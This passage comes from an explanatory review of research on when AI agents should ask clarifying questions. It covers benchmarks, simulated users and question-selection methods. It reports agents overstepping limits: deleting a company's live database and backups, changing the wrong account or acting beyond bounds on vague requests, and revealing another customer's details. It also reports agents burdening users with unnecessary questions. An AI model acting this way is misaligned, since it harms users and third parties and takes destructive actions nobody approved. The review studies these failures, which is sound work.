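|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
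| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The count and the full list both show that two records match, but the older agents acted far more often after seeing the count. They could have opened the second record with one more search, but most did so in fewer than half of their runs. They rarely acted in runs where they opened it, but acted in about three quarters of the others. Because the agents chose whether to look, this comparison doesn't prove that looking kept them from acting. But when the researchers raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, it went from opening the second record in under 10% of runs to over 90%, and it then acted in under 5%.

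When the search count included the second record, the newest models always opened it and then never acted. When a second record existed but nothing indicated it, they acted almost as often as when there was only one, as the proof predicts. The note made them cautious, but they refrained from acting just as often when only one record existed, because the note was the same in both cases.

What the user said also affected the older agents. When the user asked them to delete a folder without describing it and the record showed one item inside, the more decisive agents deleted it in 67% of runs. This fell to 28% when the user added that the folder was empty, apparently because the false statement gave the agents something to check. But the statement "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" raised cancellations from 65% to 78% when the search showed two.

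Zhao and colleagues tested whether the same problem would arise in tau-bench, an established set of simulated customer-service conversations. They added a second customer with the same name and postal code to 87 tasks. The benchmark's original search tool returns only the first match. When the added customer came first in the records, 13 older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which ran on 40 of the tasks, did so in about a fifth.

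Listing every match reduced these errors to about 4% to 5% of conversations, but agents then often revealed the other customer's details to the user. A search tool that required a street address and returned an account only if the address matched worked better. Agents with this tool completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was no second customer, and never changed the wrong account. This approach assumes that the user knows the address and gives it truthfully.

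### The harm from guessing

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which an agent, reportedly working on a test environment for the company PocketOS, deleted the company's live database and backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. To study such errors safely, the researchers built UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 maintenance tasks in software operations, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release.

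Each task has 32 versions, making 2,208 instructions in total. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. Only the wording changes, while the files and the correct action stay the same. Five combinations of model and harness, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4, ran every version without anyone approving their actions.

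In runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The paper's abstract wrongly applies the higher range to all runs.

Performance fell most when the target was vague. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one". A vaguely stated action had a smaller effect, lowering the figure from 50.9% to 29.4%, because agents could often work out what to do once they knew which object the user meant.

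The possible damage hardly affected whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread to a shared system. Value-of-information reasoning implies that they should have been much more cautious in the second case. None of the five combinations responded much to the change in wording, though it may have been too weak a signal because nothing in the environment became more dangerous.

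Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that can see several candidates has an obvious question to ask. But when the action was at its vaguest, agents asked less often than when it was one level less vague. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the share of runs with a question fell from 63.1% to 49.6%.

Office tasks give similar results. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 45 of them, the request fits more than one item. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. The instructions tell the agent to ask a short question if a request is ambiguous, but in 38.8% of the 495 runs on these tasks, the agent sent or changed something before asking. The share ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for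 DeepSeek V3.2.

Agents made this mistake in 10.6% of runs when the items stood alone, but in 76.1% when the items were part of an email thread, a recurring meeting or a similar structure. These rates measure how often agents acted without permission, not how much harm they did, because the study counts any change as a violation.

### The cost of asking too much

An agent could avoid nearly all of these errors by asking about everything, but the user would then do much of the work. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) penalises agents both for failing to ask and for asking too many questions. Annotators hid three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. These gaps, called blockers, are missing details, ambiguous requests or contradictions, and an agent has to resolve all of them to finish the task.

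Recall is the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a blocker. The score combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolves four of five blockers. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

| Model | Database tasks: recall | Database tasks: precision | Database tasks: solved (with full information) | Programming tasks: solved (with full information) |
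|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 62% | 38% (91%) | 12% (69%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 47% | 34% (89%) | 7% (88%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 23% | 38% | 17% (86%) | 2% (64%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15% | 25% | 5% (87%) | 3% (72%) |

The number of blockers explains much of the drop for Opus 4.6. If an agent has a 62% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in about 15% of attempts (0.62⁴). Each model had three attempts, which gives about a 38% chance of resolving all four at least once. An agent can ask fairly well and still fail most tasks if each task has several blockers.

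Ask-F1 gives little indication of which error matters more. On a task with four blockers, an agent that resolves all four and asks one unnecessary question scores 89%. An agent that resolves only three and asks no unnecessary questions scores 86%, although it can't finish the task. The score also treats every question as equally annoying and every blocker as equally important, so it should be reported with the success rate.

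*iPrefBench* tests whether agents ask for things they could find out themselves. Its 130 phone tasks come with a history of 3,051 things the user has done. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. Asking about the restaurant therefore lowers the agent's precision, and failing to ask about the time lowers its recall.

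Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only the user knew, the highest share among seven models. About a third of its requests were unnecessary or repeated. Agents given more of the user's history asked fewer unnecessary questions, but they were no better at asking the necessary ones. For example, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for 33.6% of the details only the user knew when it had no history, but only 21.2% when it had the full history.

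The researchers then told two models to look for gaps and ask about them before starting work. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, and it asked for 85.0% of the details only the user knew, up from 25.7%. But its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, and it sent 1.37 messages per task instead of 0.24. That is a gain in success rate of about 13 percentage points per extra message. On these figures, the extra messages are worthwhile if a successful task benefits the user at least eight times as much as answering a message inconveniences them.

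Some questions are more trouble than others. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, give each question a cost between 1 and 3:

cost = 1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)

A language model rates how easy the question is to read and answer, out of 20, and how useful the reply is likely to be, out of 10. A question is useful only if the task needs the answer, the user can give it, and it isn't already in the conversation or available through a tool. These ratings determine the question's effort score. If "Which client?" was rated 18 and 9, its effort score would be 1.2. "Is your name still on the account?" might be just as easy but get only 1 for usefulness, which would raise its effort score to 2.0. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human annotators agreed with this measure about which took more effort 75% of the time, excluding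 ties.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on simulated customer service and shopping. Without a limit, agents asked 2.84 questions per conversation. Limits of one to three questions reduced the total burden on the user by 36% to 73%, while agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user, because a limit that prevents two trivial questions may also block the one that would have prevented a serious mistake.

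Asking many questions didn't reliably help. For the same burden on the user, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much from their questions as any other model. A review step also helped agents choose what to ask. Before sending a question, the agent checked it against a record of the user's earlier replies and dropped or rewrote it if necessary. This reduced the burden on the user by another 13% and lowered the average task score only from 44.7 to 43.9.

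The study also tested an adapted version of Dong and colleagues' procedure. In customer service, it burdened the user slightly more than setting no limit did (30.7 compared with 29.5 on a scale of 0 to 100), and its task score was lower (47.4 compared with 49.4). This wasn't a full test of the original, because the adapted version compared a question's information gain with a threshold and left out the harm a mistake would do. The results still suggest that a sound formula isn't much use if the model's estimates are poor.

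### When a reply comes too late

A question can also lose its value as the work goes on. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 84 of the incomplete tasks from LHAW. Agents received the missing information in a user message after a chosen share, such as 10% or 50%, of the number of actions they needed with full information. They couldn't ask for it themselves. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

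| Tasks and missing item | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal was worth almost as much 10% of the way through a task as at the start, but it lost most of its value by 30%. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark falls at the first or second action, and in practice the agent had to learn the goal before doing any real work.

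According to the paper's abstract, information of any kind does more harm than good after the halfway point. The results on SWE-Bench Pro contradict this, since agents that learned the goal or the input at 90% still did much better than those that never learned it. This is probably because an agent can rewrite code when it finds out what the user wanted. The design may also make late replies look better than they are. In some of these tasks, the agent needed only one action with full information, so all five messages arrived at the same point. Each row covers only 18 to 28 pairings of a task and a model, which may explain why some scores rise again after falling.

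Agents discover some gaps only while they work, so they can't ask about everything at the start. When Elfeki and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's tools for exploring the database, the share of blockers it resolved by asking questions fell from 63% to 11%. It makes sense for an agent to check the goal before it begins, ask about other gaps when it finds them, and always ask before an action it can't undo.

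Gulati and colleagues also recorded when agents chose to ask questions in 300 runs on TheAgentCompany's office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers call the questions about goals severely late, but this is hard to establish because the timing of goal information made no clear difference on these tasks. Agents solved only 20% of the tasks even with full information.

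### How often deployed agents ask

Most tests use simulated users, so records of real use are valuable. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses about 500,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

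When Claude Code stopped before finishing, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%), and seek approval for an action (11%). Many of its questions in practice are therefore about permission or preference rather than a detail the user forgot to mention.

In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If this is right, most actions belong in the upper rows of the table of mistakes, where guessing is often reasonable. But the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be higher, because an agent may take hundreds of harmless steps before one that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

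Anthropic warns that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as its planning mode may affect how often it asks. Claude classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking them by hand. The figures leave out requests on which Claude Code guessed without stopping, so they can't measure how often it failed to ask when it should have.

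## How far can simulated users be trusted?

In most of the tests described so far, a simulated user answered the agent's questions. This makes it practical to repeat a test thousands of times, but the simulated user can affect the score. A simulated manager who names Northgate before the agent asks makes the agent look better than it is, and one who invents a deadline makes it look worse.

### What a simulated user knows and says

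The designer of a simulated user must decide what it knows, what it may reveal and what form its replies take. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to play the customers of an online shop and an airline. Zhao and colleagues later added customers with matching names to this test. GPT-4 receives an instruction that the agent never sees. In one example, it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money. GPT-4 also sees the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls. It replies in ordinary sentences and sends a stop signal to end the conversation.

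A program then compares the final database with the correct result and checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed. This works only if the instruction leaves a single correct outcome. If it didn't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and reviewed the tasks it rarely solved. Because the instructions have to settle these details, the simulated customers know exactly what they want, unlike a manager who has no view on the regional breakdown until they see a draft.

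In 2024, the best agent, GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the 115 shop tasks and 35.2% of the 50 airline tasks. Its chance of solving the same shop task in all eight attempts was below 25%. The researchers minimized the agent's randomness but let the simulated customer's wording vary, so much of this inconsistency probably began with the wording.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserBench*, controlled the replies more tightly. GPT-4o plays a traveller whose preferences the agent has to discover before it recommends flights, hotels or restaurants. It first classifies the agent's message, and the type of message determines the reply:

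| What the agent does | What the traveller does |
|---|---|
| Asks about a specific preference the traveller has | Hints at that preference |
| Asks about a specific preference the traveller doesn't have | Reports no preference on that point |
| Asks a general question about preferences | Asks for a more specific question |
| Writes anything else | Continues the conversation without revealing a preference |

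A simulated traveller who wants a direct flight might say that they have a tight schedule and like routes with little transit time. If the agent goes three turns without asking a successful question, the traveller volunteers a randomly chosen preference.

An agent earns 1 point for the best option in each part of the trip and 0.8 for one that meets every preference but costs more. When models could recommend only one option for each part, GPT-4o had the highest average score of the 11 models, 0.33. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most preferences with its own questions, but only 26% of them.

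### Where the replies go wrong

Letting a simulated user volunteer information keeps a conversation from stalling, but it also rewards agents that ask badly. Qwen3-8B learned 28.9% of the simulated traveller's preferences and GPT-4o learned 27.3%, but the traveller volunteered 17.7 percentage points of Qwen's total and only 3.3 of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o therefore learned more by asking, despite its slightly lower total. Qian and colleagues report the two sources separately, and any test in which the simulated user volunteers information should do the same.

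UserBench also favours specific questions. "Do you have any preferences for the car?" counts as too general and gets no information, while "What exact model of the car do you like?" counts as specific. A real traveller could easily answer the first question with everything that matters about the car. Open questions helped most in GuessingGame, and an agent that had learned to ask them would do worse with UserBench's simulated traveller than with a person.

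Simulated users can also add their own requirements. The personas in PersonaCUABench did this when they gave Li and colleagues' agents improvised replies that contradicted the task. Simulated users can agree too easily as well. In one τ-bench conversation, a customer who wanted a less bright lamp approved the agent's suggestion without checking the lamp's features. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers make such mistakes too and that agents should cope with them. That is a fair defence of an occasional mistake, but it doesn't show that simulated customers make the same mistakes as people, or make them as often.

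### What happened when 451 people took over

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people for each task. Thirty-one language models played the same customers, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, reaching 77.8% at most. It did worse with four models that developers had trained to imitate users or people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following the instructions.

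The customers also behaved differently, as these figures for GPT-4o show:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain wording | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When the agent opened the wrong reservation, one person playing the customer wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. Simulated customers also tended to reveal more at the start. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. This leaves the agent less to ask about, which removes part of the test.

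The researchers' main example of this is less clear than the averages. A person returning an air purifier needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three, but both gave their name and postcode as soon as the agent asked. The person's lookup failed with an authentication error and GPT-4o's didn't, so at least some of the extra turns had nothing to do with how much the customer revealed.

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores, four for the customer's behaviour, one for how closely the agent's success rates match those with people, and one for how closely the customer's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. Each behaviour score averages comparisons of the form

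similarity = 100 × 2 × smaller value ÷ (simulated value + human value)

GPT-4o scores about 7 for very short messages (100 × 2 × 1.0 ÷ 30.0). Separate groups of people score 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scores 76.0. More capable models are often no better at simulating users. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 61.7.

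This index alone is not enough for choosing a simulator when the main goal is accurate success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, yet the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 8.1 percentage points across tasks of different difficulty, which is as close as the groups of people were to each other. For DeepSeek V3.1, the difference was 11.9 points. A simulated user can apparently sound quite unlike a person and still test the agent at about the right difficulty, perhaps because some of its faults help the agent and others hinder it.

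Asking the simulator to behave more like a person didn't work well either. In the 50-task sample, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but uncertain wording rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

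The human data has weaknesses too. The participants were acting out a written instruction, so they knew what they wanted as precisely as the models did. The researchers also used GPT-5 to remove conversations with poor role-playing. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject the messiest customers, the real gap between human and simulated users is larger than the study found.

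Replacing the simulated customer with a person wouldn't settle whether the agent had done well, because people often disagree with τ-bench's program. In 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, the person playing the customer thought the agent had succeeded. In a third of those it marked as successes, the person thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. People can be wrong about whether an agent changed an order correctly, but the program also doesn't count reasonable solutions that its designers didn't foresee. Simulated users' opinions are no substitute for people's, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a scale with three steps.

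### Which people does a simulated user resemble?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On the 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two laboratories using different customer models could therefore report scores almost nine points apart for the same agent.

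The researchers then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, each attempt four tasks from a set of 18. They had chosen the set by running every task five times with a simulated customer and picking three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. This selection fixed the agent's average success rate with the simulated customer at 50%, and its average with people in the United States was 45.2%.

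This small difference hides larger ones in both directions. The agent never solved three of the tasks with a simulated customer, but it succeeded on them 30.8% of the time with people. On three others, its success rate fell from 60% with a simulated customer to 39.0% with people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation makes the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately hard ones look too easy.

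The result for the hardest tasks is partly due to how those tasks were chosen. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than that score suggests. Repeating the simulation would also have raised their average. This doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, since a repeat should have stayed near 60% or moved towards the agent's overall average of 68%. That drop is better evidence of a real difference, though it comes from only three tasks.

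The agent also served some people much worse than others. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The study recruited by race and dialect together, so their effects can't be separated, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task. The simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An evaluator using only a standard simulated user would not have discovered that the agent served these groups differently.

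Giving the simulated customer a nationality did not reliably bring its results closer to those of real participants. Adding a typical first name and a home city moved the simulated success rates 7.9 points closer to those of Indian participants, but 8.6 points further from those of Kenyan participants.

Both studies found simulated customers far more polite than people, but other differences were less consistent. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as wordy, whereas those in Seshadri and colleagues' conversations wrote about as many words per message as people did and took about as many turns. The wordiness may therefore depend on the model and the set-up.

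### Limiting the user, or making it difficult

One response to these problems is to give the simulated user less freedom. With a fixed script like ClarEval's, the simulated user can't invent a deadline, but it also can't usefully answer a good question that the script doesn't cover.

InteractComp's yes-or-no format prevents simulated users from revealing more than the agent asked for, but it also makes the agent ask more questions than it would need to ask a person. If the manager had many clients, for example, an agent that could learn the client's name from one open question would need several yes-or-no questions. The number of questions in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how many a real user would have to answer.

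Researchers can also let the simulated user respond freely and read the conversations afterwards. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed shop tasks and traced four (10%) to errors or ambiguities in the instruction given to the simulated customer. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations and blamed the simulated customer alone in 40% of them. The sets of tasks differ, but much of the gap is probably because Yao and colleagues counted only faulty instructions, while Seshadri and colleagues could also blame a customer who acted badly on a clear instruction.

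The same audit found that people were at fault in 62.2% of failed conversations, more often than simulated customers were. This complicates tests of clarification, because when a customer is vague or misunderstands something, a good question from the agent might have prevented the failure. Simulated customers give agents fewer chances to show this skill, and labeling a failure "user error" can hide the fact that the agent lacks it.

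Several newer tests therefore make the user difficult on purpose. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts with 1,020 unclear queries, each followed by a clarifying question, and continues each dialogue in six versions, with a user who is precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory, factually wrong or unwilling to answer. A model reads the dialogue and decides whether to ask again or answer. It should usually answer the precise and unwilling users and ask the other four again.

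| | Precise user | Contradictory user | Refusing user | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4% | 88.7% | 39.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 91.9% | 35.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 97.4% | 14.5% | 72.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6% | 42.4% | 72.9% | 57.9% |
| A program that always asks again | 0% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

The last row is a calculation, not a result from the paper. It shows how much the average depends on the mix of users, because four of the six types reward asking again. o3 averaged 64.2%, below a program that doesn't read the dialogue. The separate columns are more useful than the average because they show, for example, that Gemini handled contradictions almost perfectly but nearly always kept questioning a user who had declined to say more.

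The dialogues were written in advance, so every model gets the same replies and none gets an answer to its own question. A good question therefore scores no higher than a bad one in this part of the test. Luo and colleagues also stop after two or three turns because they expect longer simulated conversations to become less natural and accumulate errors. Two annotators judged whether to keep each item in a sample of the opening queries and questions. They agreed on 86% of the items, or 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This supports the quality of the questions but doesn't show that real users are contradictory in the way the simulated ones are.

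In *Drift-Bench*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the simulated user respond to the agent's questions. They introduce faults into tasks that at least two of three models could solve in their complete form, and give the user one of five decision-making styles. An avoidant user, for example, hesitates to give details, and a dependent one asks the agent what it thinks would work best. Different models play the user in different cases, so the results depend less on the habits of any one model. The faults reduced performance by about 40%. Asking questions helped agents when they could inspect the files or database themselves but made results worse when they worked through outside services. The benefit also varied with the user's style.

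The simulated user receives both the faulty request and the original intention, so that it can guide the agent to the right goal. This probably makes asking look more useful than it is. The setup is realistic if the user left something out, but not if the user is mistaken, because someone who believes a folder is empty can't tell the agent that it contains a file.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) varies how cooperative, consistent, patient and wordy the simulated user is, while keeping the user's hidden intention the same. An evaluator can then see whether an agent finds that intention with an ideal user, and how much worse it does with a vague or inconsistent one. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but they can't predict an agent's success in ordinary use unless someone also measures how often real users behave in each way.

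### What survives a change of simulator

The finding that agents often don't ask for missing information is fairly reliable. An agent decides whether to ask its first question before the simulated user has answered anything, so the quality of the answers can't affect that decision. Agents also asked at low rates whether replies were yes-or-no (InteractComp), free-form (PersonaCUABench) or absent (AM-Bench). The finding is less reliable mainly when the simulated user also writes the opening request, because the wording may make missing information easier or harder to notice.

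How much an agent gains from asking is much less certain, because the gain depends on the simulated user's replies. A user who volunteers the draft when asked about the client gives the agent two pieces of information for one question, and a user who adds a false condition can make a good question harmful. Exact success rates are also unreliable, since changing only the model that plays the customer produced a nine-point range.

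Most people use benchmarks to compare agents, but neither study with people tested whether simulated users rank agents as real users would, because each used only one agent in its human conversations. Zhou and colleagues also ran five simulated customers with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the customers' index scores came out in nearly the same order, but this compares simulators rather than agents. A simulated user that adds the same number of points to every agent's score won't change the agents' ranking. One that reveals everything at the start may change it, because it most helps the agents that are worst at asking.

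Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with human users and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order. For tests of clarification, the human trials would be most useful if participants brought their own tasks, since a person reading from an instruction has already been told what the agent is supposed to find out.

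## Can agents be taught to gather information better?

The simplest methods change only the software around the model. Others calculate how useful each possible question would be before the agent asks one, and the most ambitious retrain the model.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

An agent repairing software has to write code and also notice when the request leaves something out. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, give these jobs to two agents. The main agent explores and edits the code, while an intent agent reads the record of that work and looks for missing information. They tested this on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software issues that Vijayvargiya and colleagues also shortened. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the revised paper, gives these shares of solved tasks:

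| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 54.8% | not given |
| One agent does both jobs | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| A second agent looks for gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full information | 70.4% | 72.8% |

Missing information cost Claude 15.6 points. A single agent that could ask questions recovered 6.4 of them, and the pair recovered 14.6.

The pair with Claude also chose well when not to ask. It asked nothing on 31.2% of tasks and solved 76.9% of these, while an agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6%, so not asking did little harm. These figures imply that on the remaining tasks, asking raised the success rate from about 44% to 66%. Kimi reached the same overall score but asked on 87% of tasks, averaging 8.7 questions to Claude's 3.1.

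With the second agent, questions also came earlier. A single Claude agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, while the pair asked 85% of theirs in the early and middle stages, when there was less code to redo.

A separate test found a much smaller benefit. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the method with four models, including GPT-5.5, on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Each incomplete task came with a list of the questions an agent should ask. With the two-agent method, agents asked 23.6% of the listed questions, compared with 19.3% for a model that simply had permission to ask. But a smaller share of the questions they asked were on the list (33.0%, compared with 41.6%). F1, which combines the two measures, was 27.3% with the two-agent method and 25.3% without it. The benefit may have been small because these tasks are short, so the second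 agent has little work to review before the main agent writes its program. The two studies also measured different things, and an agent can solve a task without asking every question on a list.

### Calculating which question to ask

A program can also choose the question. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, do this for games of 20 Questions and for film recommendations, without retraining the model. Suppose an agent has learned that a hidden person is male and was born in the 20th century. The next round goes as follows:

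1. The model lists people who might fit, such as Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie and Elvis Presley. It checks each one against the earlier replies and discards those that contradict them. The program treats the rest as equally likely.
2. The model proposes several questions that might divide the list.
3. For every question and every person on the list, the model estimates the probability of a "yes".
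4. The program calculates each question's expected information gain and asks the best one.
5. It adds the reply to the history and starts again.

Step 4 uses a form of the expected gain that is easier to compute than the drop in entropy over the candidates, but equal to it:

expected gain = uncertainty about the reply − average uncertainty about the reply once the person is known

The paper illustrates the calculation with these values, in bits:

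| Question | Uncertainty about the reply | Uncertainty once the person is known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about Europe divides the list almost evenly, and the reply is clear for nearly everyone on it. The reply to the question about metal is almost as hard to predict, but it would be just as hard to predict if the agent already knew who the person was, so it doesn't help identify him. A program that chose questions only for their unpredictable replies might waste a turn on the one about metal.

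Across six models and three sets of 100 hidden items, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 points on average over letting the model ask whatever it liked. With GPT-4o, the results were:

| How the agent chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asked whatever it liked | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model picked from the proposed questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
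| The program picked the most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM without discarding contradicted candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The last row shows how much the method depends on the list of candidates. A precise calculation based on a flawed list can give worse results than no calculation. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often proposed candidates that earlier replies had ruled out, and that it was overconfident in a few candidates. Both problems got worse as the history grew.

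Discarding candidates doesn't correct every error. If the model never proposes the right person, the program will choose questions that only distinguish between wrong candidates. The model also checks the candidates, so an error about where someone was born could remove the right one. To limit this, the program discards a candidate only when the model rates the earlier reply as very unlikely for that person. The program also simplifies by treating the remaining candidates as equally likely. If a manager has two clients and writes to Northgate nine times out of ten, Northgate is the more likely recipient.

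BED-LLM also doesn't weigh the burden of asking a question against the harm of a mistake. It suits a game in which the agent has 20 questions to use, but an agent doing real work would still need a rule for when to stop asking.

For programming tasks, Fang and colleagues test whether the answer to a question would change the program, rather than estimating probabilities. Their method, CONTRA, proposes questions, each with two plausible answers, and drops any that are irrelevant or already settled by the instructions. It then writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps a question only if at least two of the three programs for each answer agree on an output and that output differs between the two answers. For a program that sorts names, CONTRA would probably keep a question about whether capital letters matter, but it would drop one about what to call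 a variable.

CONTRA had an F1 score of 41.2%, compared with 27.3% for the two-agent method, but it still missed 62% of the questions on the lists. Its filter, which runs programs, also removes some good questions. Without that step, GPT-5-mini asked 38.9% of the listed questions instead of 34.6%, but the share of its questions that were on the list fell from 36.2% to 28.0%.

### Giving an early question credit for a later success

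Training can make the model itself better at asking questions. An early example, *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024), used the game 20 Questions with a list of eight candidates. Llama 2 7B proposed questions until it found one that split the list in half. The researchers made 55,000 pairs, each with one such question and a less informative one, and trained the model to prefer the better question. Its success rate rose from 56.7% to 68.9% on new items from familiar categories and from 51.1% to 61.1% on everyday things from new categories. Training it only to imitate good questions lowered success to 46.6% and 42.2%, respectively.

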